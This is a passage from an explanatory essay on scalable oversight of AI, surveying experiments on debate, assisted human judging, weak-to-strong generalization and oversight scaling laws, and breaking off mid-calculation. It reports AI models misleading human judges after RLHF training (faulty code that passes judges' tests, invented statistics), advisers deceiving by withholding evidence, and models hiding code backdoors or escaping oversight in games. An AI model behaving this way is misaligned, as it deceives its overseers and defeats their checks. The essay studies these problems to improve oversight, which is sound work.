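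This requires a decision about which questions count towards the 1%. Doctors might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally get, but if trained debaters steer every debate towards strange questions within that 1%, the doctors would be wrong nearly every time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar effect when AI systems do safety research, because training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves mostly those they miss.

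A commenter asked how to measure the error rate on questions that have no known answers. One reply was that larger and more expert teams could check some of the answers. Another was to allow more and more errors until the debates stopped being useful, then allow slightly fewer. This gives a workable error allowance, but doesn't show that it is large enough to be safe. Trials of debate have also had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) both state their results in their titles.

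### Doing only what people can judge

The doctors could also refuse the injection and tell the agent to look for a cure they understand. This keeps the agent away from plans that raise the five obstacles to judgment, though it overcomes none of them. The doctors would rely on knowing how a treatment worked to spot one that merely hid the symptoms. The two hypotheses' disagreement about the injection would remain unresolved.

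The cost depends on what a failure would do. Here are invented results for 1,000 patients who can have either the injection or an older drug that doctors understand:

| Treatment | If the injection heals the cells | If it only passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Older drug | 200 recover | 200 recover |
| Injection | 900 recover | nobody recovers |

Refusing the injection gives up 700 recoveries if it works and saves 200 if it doesn't. To get the most recoveries on average, the doctors should use it if the chance that it works is above 22%. If a false cure would also kill everyone who took it, and a death counted as much as a recovery, that chance would have to be above 63%. For a plan that might kill everyone on Earth, they would need to be almost certain that it works. The rule is therefore easiest to defend for the most dangerous plans. Its users don't have to estimate the chance of success,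 which they can't do well in these cases.

A strict version would have blocked some good medicine, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. A looser version would allow the injection for 50 volunteers and then wait ten years to see whether a hidden disease appears. Such a trial would help to separate the hypotheses, but it isn't possible for a plan that affects everybody at once and can't be undone.

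The rule can also apply to how the agent looks for a cure. Taylor and colleagues contrast a plan to rent computers for a search with a plan to build large numbers of robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. People could choose between these plans without knowing any biology.

Competition is the most serious objection. Christiano and colleagues worry that systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted results may be very effective, which would give somebody strong reasons to build one. Taylor and colleagues similarly argue that if safety methods don't keep up with the intelligence of the systems, a large gap would open between what people can achieve safely and what they can achieve efficiently. A hospital that refuses the injection protects its own patients, but it can't stop another hospital from using the injection.

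### Leaving the verdict to later

People may understand the injection in twenty years. In the appendices to their work on the vault, Christiano and colleagues propose that an AI should keep people safe, give them room to become wiser and leave the hard questions to their future selves. Meanwhile, it could acquire resources for them so that they could still act once they had decided.

They also sketch how to turn this into a goal for a powerful system:

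1. The AI predicts several possible futures, and today's person chooses whom to trust from among the people in them. Usually this will be a version of themselves from the next day.
2. That version makes the same kind of choice about whom to trust next.
3. The chain continues through wiser and wiser people.
4. The AI predicts how much the last person would like each action available today, and acts on that.

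Each choice is meant to be easy. For example, if one possible version of a person missed a meal and the other ate, the person would probably trust the one who ate. Nobody today has to understand the distant future, because each person judges only what happens over about a day.

Unlike the other proposals so far, this one could help people who don't yet know what they want. It could also help people who lack knowledge or a concept, if they eventually acquire it. In the injection example, the last person in the chain might know exactly what happens in the nerve cells and say that the patients never recovered.

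The AI might find it easier to change people's opinions than to serve them. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have a person in one possible future judge a different future, so that the AI can't raise a future's score by making the people in it easy to please. They also consider a ten-second advertisement designed to make someone want to fill the world with paperclips five years after seeing it. Nothing in those five years looks wrong. But the person could just as easily have seen many other advertisements, and nearly all of those versions of the person would dislike paperclips. Comparing the versions shows that the one who wants paperclips is unusual, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement works. The same comparison might expose an injection that subtly changed people's choices. Christiano and colleagues call this their best guess and say that making it precise raises many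 complications, partly because the AI must answer questions about futures that never happen.

Small mistakes could also add up. If each day carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a lasting mistake, only about 3% of ten-year chains would avoid one. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since their daily choices affect who they will be tomorrow. But people don't usually have a powerful system choosing among their possible future selves.

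The proposal also depends on the distinction it was supposed to help people make. To choose between two possible future versions of themselves, today's patient has to know which one is well. If the AI reports only that both pass every test, the patient may start the chain by entrusting the decision to someone whose nerve cells are dying. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this by assuming that somebody has already solved the problem of getting honest answers. Actually waiting avoids some of this problem, because people can watch what happens, but patients who needed the cure will die in the meantime.

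### Predicting the answer

An AI might save time by predicting what people would say after long reflection. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page thought a system could predict a person's reply to a new picture. The same commenter also hoped to build systems that respect people's preferences about how those systems think, including when to stop and ask.

Taylor and colleagues discuss the related goal of having a system do what a trusted person would have done, given time to think. If a system pursued this correctly, the result should be no worse than if the trusted person had the system's abilities. But a system told to match a person's decision as closely as possible might operate on their brain to find out what they would have decided. Predicting an expert may also be harder than doing the expert's job. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed model of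 the engineer's mind as well as knowledge of engines.

Predicted reflection could, in principle, help with every obstacle. The imagined doctors can have centuries to study, learn any concept their minds can hold, see inside every cell and settle what they mean by recovery. A language model could already predict that doctors want patients to recover and not merely to pass tests, so there is little need to ask doctors which of these two hypotheses is right.

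The reply to the commenter, that a system can't rely on a concept it is still learning, applies here too. The system can use earlier, easier conclusions to guide harder ones, but then someone has to explain how the process starts and how far to trust its first steps. Even for a language model that knows what a "user" is, "reflection" and "informed" raise the same problem. No one has ever seen a fully informed doctor, so there is no record of what one would say. If a system took "informed" to mean "shown every test result", its imagined doctors would still declare the patients cured even if they had a thousand years to think.

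## Experiments with human judges

Several experiments have measured how often people make mistakes when they have only a few minutes to think, or when a machine knows more than they do. In most of these studies, people judge facts, such as whether a program works, rather than what somebody wants. The results still matter for disambiguation queries, because a doctor who can't tell a real cure from a false one can't usefully say which of the two they meant. The formula given earlier also converts an error rate into the number of bits a learner gains from each answer.

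### Working with an unreliable machine

Someone has to know the right answers to count a judge's mistakes. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses a design called *sandwiching*, in which an AI model knows more than one group of people and less than another. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model, and the experts only mark the results at the end. The non-experts are in the position everybody would be in if AI systems knew more than any person.

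Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with published answers, so they didn't need the experts. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other covered short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Five people worked on each set, and they could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

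| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, using the best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Some asked it for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. Others asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies. Their confidence was less reliable. When the four voters' combined confidence reached the top of the scale, treated as 99%, they were right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. A learner that took the 99% at face value would use odds of 99 to 1 that the answer was right, but the odds on the exam questions were about 4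 to 1.

Two choices probably made the results look better. The participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. In a case beyond human understanding, nobody could show them the correct answer. The researchers also left out the best participant in each group, who had beaten the model without help. This kept the non-experts' performance below the model's, as the design requires, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help.

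### When the help is wrong

The benefit of combining people and machines looks much smaller with recent models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave more than 420 people recruited online science problems, long stories, factual questions and conversations in which somebody might be lying. On the eight sets of questions used for the comparison, the majority answer of several people was right 50% of the time, and the model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time. The researchers then used the people's answer wherever the model's confidence was low and theirs was higher. This raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did not show which ones.

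Another experiment tested *assisted evaluation*, in which AI helps a judge assess work they could not assess alone. On the questions where the model was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. It rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right but by only 5 where the model was wrong, and the smaller rise could have been due to chance.

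A larger study from October 2026 found that help can make people worse at catching a model's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Many of these resembled real safety work, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a chatbot was being deceptive. Three people voted on each item. In one version, they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order and with a reason for each. Scaled to 1,000 items, the results were:

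| Items | Number | People right without help | People right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's own answer is wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet's own answer is right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong, the number that people got right fell by almost half. In another version, Google's model Gemini split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the person. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36% to 22%. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that this help worked. Without help, people recognised 90% of the dangerous plans in one set, compared with 85% with Gemini's help and 81% with Sonnet's.

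Sometimes the list contained the right answer, but Sonnet had ranked a wrong one first. In these cases, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time in a set of questions about lying and 16% in a set about values, even though they couldn't see the ranking. Picking at random from three candidates would have been right a third of the time. A short, plausible explanation may have been enough to make the wrong answer attractive.

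Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so some of the difference may come from something other than the help. Neither assistant could search the web, although the models could when they answered the factual questions alone. Shi and colleagues also sorted the items using a separate answer from the same model, which may have differed from the advice people saw.

If the pattern holds when a system asks people what they meant, the system shouldn't present its preferred interpretation with reasons for it, because people would then be less likely to correct that interpretation when it was wrong. This would happen even if the system wasn't designed to steer them.

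Fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind suggest a better way to ask. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by an AI model, then focused on 280 sentences that a second, fact-checking model was unsure about. One group saw only the second model's search results and the passages it had selected. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people without help. Where the model's verdict was right, they scored 79%, compared with 71% for unaided people, and where it was wrong, they did no worse. Another group also saw the model's reasoning and verdict. They scored 86% where the verdict was right but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

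In the Parkinson's injection example, this would mean showing the doctors the measurements without the agent's conclusion. The agent would still choose which measurements to show, and Jain and colleagues did not test a model that was trying to mislead anyone.

Splitting a question into parts, as in amplification, had mixed results in Xu and colleagues' study. On the questions about which the model was least confident, it raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for long stories but lowered it by 42 points for graduate-level science, though each figure rests on few questions. It made no difference for detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be deceptive, the model produced smaller questions about gardening. None of them was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so correct answers to all of them would not have settled the original question.

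### One adviser or two

Someone who has to rely on an expert may do better with two experts who disagree. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the same collection of stories that Bowman and colleagues used. The judge could not read the story and had to choose between two answers to a question about it. In a debate, two people who had read the story each defended a different answer. In a *consultancy*, the judge talked to one adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Debaters and advisers could both show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

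Most of the 19 participants belonged to the New York University debate team. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, in which they heard from a single adviser. Advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, usually by withholding passages that would have exposed them. In a debate, the opponent could quote those passages. Judges saw only 3.5% of the story in the average debate, so they didn't succeed by reading most of it.

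When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78% accuracy against 80%). GPT-4 repeated its quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. Within a few months, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave a newer version of GPT-4 the same sort of task and had it choose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each turn. Their 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

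If mistakes in both directions are equally common, these figures mean that an answer carried 0.03 bits of information without an adviser, 0.24 bits with one and 0.47 bits after a debate. A learner would therefore need about half as many answers from judges who had heard a debate as from judges who had heard one adviser. Judges were at least 75% confident in their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right, so a system could treat the less confident answers as "I don't know".

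When Khan and colleagues used AI models as judges, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. That is encouraging for debate, since future systems will probably be more persuasive. But the result depends on the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge could not find out. The doctors judging the injection would need an equivalent, such as laboratory results that neither side could fake.

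The judges in both studies also had no prior opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a test on claims about COVID-19, on which people already had opinions. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after an AI debate and fell from 61% to 60% after a conversation with a single AI adviser. Among people with mainstream beliefs, the single adviser lowered accuracy from 63% to 56%. This confirms that a debate between two advisers helps people more than a conversation with one, but people were still wrong 30% of the time after a debate.

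The form of the debate may matter too. Jain and colleagues tested a very short version, in which the fact-checking model argued once for each side, without rebuttals. It had no measurable effect on people's accuracy, and the researchers suspect people ignored it.

### Training a model to win approval

In these studies, the judge's answers had no effect on the machine. But in practice, developers train language models on human ratings, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate some of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers that the second one scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training changes the human judges' error rate.

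The researchers used two small language models, one that answered questions about the same collection of stories and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew the programming language Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training. The researchers trained the story model in two ways, using ratings of this particular task or ratings of chatbots in general.

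| What people judged | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story answers, trained on ratings of this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story answers, trained on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly any more correct. In the first row, the judges were wrong more than half the time after the training. For programs, if mistakes in both directions are equally common, a verdict carried 0.10 bits of information before the training and 0.005 bits after it. A learner would need about nineteen times as many verdicts to learn the same amount, although the programming problems were no harder.

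A pilot study had found that people checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, the model wrote faulty programs that passed all of the three to five tests a judge devised, which it had never seen. Its code was also harder to read, which forced people to rely on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests but all of the judge's. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test. The story model learned to make up statistics and to keep its arguments consistent.

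The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The model misled them because its training used their approval as the target. A model trained on whether its answers were actually correct misled people much less often. This is a small real case of the problem with searching for plans that look good, and it means that an error rate measured before such training will underestimate the rate afterwards.

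The models were small and are now old, and the time limits were short. Wen and colleagues did not test whether experts with a whole day would have made the same mistakes. They note that developers who check a few answers by hand could be misled in the same way, and so might not notice that their model had stopped improving.

### Questions that people find easy

If people answer hard questions unreliably, a learner could ask easier ones. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) tried this with robots that show a person two movements and ask which is better. Unlike the studies of facts, this study used real disambiguation queries, where the hypotheses were different sets of preferences the person might have.

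Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed up to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. Cutting the range in half would narrow it fastest, so a simple method has the robot ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference nobody can see. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a popular method of this type gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. The person would choose each option half the time, and the method counts that as ruling out half the hypotheses, though the robot has learned nothing.

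Their own method scores a question by the information the robot expects to gain:

information = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's uncertainty when answering.

When the two options are identical, the robot has one bit of uncertainty about which the person will choose, but so does the person, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If half of the hypotheses clearly favour one movement and half clearly favour the other, the robot is just as uncertain, but the person knows which to choose, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

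Fifteen people tried the two methods in simulations and twelve on a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. They found the new questions easier in every setting, and in both simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the new questions. The researchers could count wrong answers only for simulated users, because there is no record of a real person's true preferences to check answers against. *Asking Smarter Questions*, the 2026 robot study described earlier, supports the general approach, since its robot learned more when it told people which difference to look at.

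However, the method has to predict which questions people will find easy. Bıyık and colleagues assume that if two options are worth *R*₁ and *R*₂ to a person, the person chooses the first with probability

*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

If the options are worth 3 and 0, the person should choose the better one 95% of the time. In this formula, a question is hard only when the options are about equally good, which leaves out cases where the options differ enormously but the person can't see how.

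One question might offer a choice between an injection that heals nerve cells and one that only makes the tests look normal. The two hypotheses about recovery strongly favour different injections, so the robot would expect a clear answer to carry about 0.72 bits of information, and the method would pick this question as an especially good one. But the doctors can't tell the injections apart and would have to guess, so their answer would carry no information. To avoid this, the method would need to model what people understand as well as what they want. Bıyık and colleagues say that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

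### Moving the comprehension limit

Choosing easier questions avoids the limits of people's understanding but doesn't extend them. The chess study by Schut and colleagues suggests that teaching can extend them, at least for experts, since all four grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often after their lesson. People can also come to agree with a machine more often by accepting its mistakes, as they did in Shi and colleagues' study. But the grandmasters had to find the moves in new puzzles by themselves, so they can't have been copying.

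Ordinary practice may also help. Jain and colleagues repeated their fact-checking test with the same pool of people after many of them had done the task before. Accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The individuals were not necessarily the same, so some of the gain may come from better checkers staying in the pool. Bowman and colleagues' participants learned the correct answer after every question, but they were only 0.7 percentage points more accurate in the second half of their work with the model.

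The practised fact-checkers no longer benefited from seeing the model's evidence. When they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence together, they did worse than they did without help. So a form of help that works for beginners may make them perform worse once they have improved, and researchers would have to keep measuring its effect.

Using AI can also stop people from learning in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran experiments in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without, assigned at random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports their finding that using AI "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities", without saving a significant amount of time on average. The random assignment makes this better evidence of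 cause and effect than Shi and colleagues' comparison. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kosmyna and others, in which people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less of what they had written.

These results are consistent with the chess study. The grandmasters studied a machine's solutions and then solved new problems without it, whereas the developers had an AI's help with the work they were supposed to learn from. The same system could probably be used in either way. But busy people will usually want the work done for them, and they may then not learn to read and debug code, which they would need to do to check an AI's programs. The comprehension limit could then fall as the systems become more capable, and the gap between the two would grow faster than it would from gains in capability alone.

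### Questions with known answers

All the error rates above come from questions that somebody could already answer. Careful readers with unlimited time had agreed on the right answers for the stories, and a full set of tests determined them for the programs. Even so, the debaters in Michael and colleagues' study thought some of the official answers were doubtful or wrong, and the researchers estimated that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%.

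The experimenters also had to create the judges' ignorance, mostly by hiding a text or limiting the time. These obstacles are easier to overcome than a lack of concepts, because a judge who has not read a story can still understand the sentences a debater quotes from it. Only the chess study deliberately looked for ideas that people lacked, and it kept only those that seemed teachable. None of the experiments put judges in the position of the 11th-century reader with a sketch of an air conditioner, who would not know what the parts were for.

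Researchers can widen the gap between judge and expert and measure how quickly mistakes increase, but the trend may not continue for questions beyond the experts' own understanding. Wen and colleagues' result gives reason for doubt, because their judges' error rate jumped while the questions stayed the same. Some important questions already have no agreed answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is secretly working against its makers. Experts may disagree about this, so an experimenter would have no standard for marking a judge's answer.

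The doctors' queries about the injection have the same problem. To measure how often the doctors were wrong, an experimenter would first have to find out whether the patients' nerve cells were alive, and could then tell the doctors the answer.

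## Experiments with AI models as judge and as questioner

Nobody can yet test people against an AI system that outperforms them at everything, but researchers can create a similar gap between two AI models. They let a weak model judge a stronger one, count the judge's mistakes against known answers, and repeat the test with a wider gap. This is much cheaper than hiring people, and it resembles what developers already do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models increasingly replace human raters because people can't keep up with the amount and complexity of AI output during training.

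### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this substitution at OpenAI to find out whether a strong model can learn from a weak judge without copying its mistakes. For each task, they did the following:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. This model was the judge, and some of its labels were wrong.
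2. They trained a large model, the student, on the judge's labels.
3. They trained the same large model on correct labels instead, to see how well it could do. This gave the ceiling.

They then measured how much of the gap between judge and ceiling the student had closed:

gap recovered = (student − judge) / (ceiling − judge).

In one test, the judge was AlexNet, an old image classifier that got 56.6% of photographs right. A student built on a stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. A student that copied AlexNet perfectly would have scored 56.6%, so this one recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, or 41.5%.

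In the main experiments, the largest student was GPT-4 and the weakest judges were far less capable models:

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About half with GPT-4 and a judge at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% when judge and student were close, almost nothing with the weakest judges |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

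This probably works because the student already learned the right concept in its earlier training, and the labels only have to indicate which concept to use. The judge's mistakes are harder to learn because they don't follow a pattern the student has already learned. Larger students repeated those mistakes less often than smaller ones.

Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks by letting the student partly trust itself. Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 30%, but the student thinks the answer is yes. With a weight of 0.75 on its own opinion, the student trains towards

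0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825,

so it overrules the judge. With the weakest judge and the strongest student, this raised the typical gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helps when the student's own concept is the right one. A student that had settled on "smiles" could use the same formula to overrule a judge who correctly said "happiness".

The preference task is the closest of the three to learning what people want, and it had the worst results. The chess results are also discouraging, because the share recovered fell as the student became stronger. Training a series of models, each slightly stronger than its teacher, helped in chess but not with preferences.

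Another chess experiment tested whether correct answers to easy cases help with hard ones. Models trained only on easy puzzles did no better on the hardest ones than models with no puzzle training, though early results on language tasks were much better. A hard puzzle takes more skill than an easy one but has the same goal, so the chess result doesn't show that an answer about a smiling doll would fail to settle a stranger case.

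Later researchers kept this design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites a 2026 Anthropic project called "Automated weak-to-strong researcher", so AI systems may now be doing some of this work.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student model that scores 60% alone can learn from a teacher that scores 70% and end up at 75%. The proposed explanation is that the two models have different knowledge. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of the questions, which leaves room to improve on both scores. If the student is right only where the teacher is also right, it adds nothing to what the teacher gets right. The paper studies this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. As its title indicates, it treats similarity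 between models as a problem for oversight.

### How success changes with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the most direct attempt so far to measure how oversight fails as the overseen system becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

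| Game | What the Guard must do | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the secret killer among them through discussion and votes | Both sides improved, Guards faster |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue | Judges improved, debaters did not |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster |
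| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guards improved, Houdinis did not |

Each model also received a separate rating for each role in each game. As in chess, the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%. The researchers then fitted lines that relate a model's rating in a game to its general rating. These lines can be flat at either end, because below some level a model is too weak to play at all and small improvements don't help, while above another level it already plays as well as the game allows.

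They also calculated whether it helps to go in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Suppose the final Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first trusted model in general ability, a single check has a 50% chance of success, and both sides' skill rises equally with general ability. If a model halfway between the two serves as an extra stage, each check succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three stages, each check succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time.

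With the best number of stages for each game, the estimated success rates at a general gap of 400 points were:

- 51.7% for Debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time
- 13.5% for Mafia
- 10.0% for Backdoor Code
- 9.4% for Wargames

For still stronger Houdinis, the estimates generally fell further, with Debate levelling off at about 50%.

These low numbers are extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. Within that range, oversight did not collapse. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest Guards. Stronger models were better at writing faults that worked, but their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

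The fitted curves can't show whether judges have a sharp comprehension limit. The formula assumes that a Guard's chances decline gradually, and the estimates assume that every model is on the sloping part of its line. A judge that no longer understood the task would be on the lower flat part, which the estimates leave out. The Guards also always knew what they were looking for. A hidden fault in a program, like the missing diamond, is a fact that is hard to see, not an outcome the judge has no concept for.

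The results depended heavily on the type of task. Greater ability favoured the overseer in three games and the attacker in one, so we can't predict whether oversight will work from a single number for the ability gap between two systems.

### Weak models as judges of debates

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate more broadly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were mostly weaker models. The nine tasks had 128 questions each and included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images.

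On every task, judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Stronger debaters also made judges somewhat more accurate. But when judges could see the same material as the debaters, they did little or no better after a debate than when answering alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is partly because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge arguments.

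When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. After a debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong ones. A system that asks a weak judge to confirm its preferred reading of a goal could therefore get the same approval for a wrong reading as for a right one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a related weakness in a small model judge, which strong and weak advisers influenced equally.

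*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains some of the mixed results. One model, the proposer, gave a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and another copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The last column shows how much the judge's score improved compared with when it heard only from the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

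| Proposer and critic → judge | Problems each could solve alone | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | 61% → 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 63% → 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 74% → 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 68% → 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 65% → 52% | −0.2 |

The judge that could solve only 13% of the puzzles gained as much from its critic as one that could solve 65% of its problems, so a critic could still help despite a large gap in ability. A judge who can't solve a puzzle may still be able to check a specific objection to a solution. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Extra rounds of argument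 didn't improve on one good objection.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) directly tested whether models can stand in for human judges by giving both the same debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar science and technology, such as organisms built from mirror-image molecules. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%.

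The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the people knew less at the start and had more room to improve. The researchers therefore also instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic. Sonnet's accuracy then fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. But a model may keep a false belief because it was instructed to, which makes it a poor substitute for a mistaken person, who can change their mind.

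Letting several model judges discuss a debate improved their accuracy only when the judges were different models. When seven copies of Sonnet discussed the debate, their accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Panels of seven did not do clearly better than panels of three, whether the judges were copies of one model or different models.

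### Whether models ask

All of this assumes that the system asks its judge questions, but current models seldom do. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when the models were given only the question, they almost always answered it. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and giving them relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask less.

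Models recognise ambiguity more often than they ask about it, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones. Su and Cardie think training rewards answers that look helpful and so discourages models from showing doubt.

Models also noticed different kinds of ambiguity than people did. People often pointed out ambiguity about scope, such as whether a question about where fighting happened in the First World War calls for a continent or a single battlefield. Models mentioned scope less often and more often pointed out that two things shared a name. A model that did ask a question might therefore choose one that its user considers beside the point.

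*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called REVOIR that asks only when the answer is likely to be worth the trouble. Suppose someone orders an omelette, and the system thinks there is an 80% chance that they want ordinary milk in it and a 20% chance that they want non-dairy milk. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Using ordinary milk without asking has an expected value of 0.8, which rises to 1 if the system asks first and gets a reliable answer. The system should therefore ask if bothering the person subtracts less than 0.2 from that value.

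The same calculation shows what happens when the judge is unreliable. If the person's answer is wrong 30% of the time and they say "non-dairy", the chance that they really want non-dairy milk is

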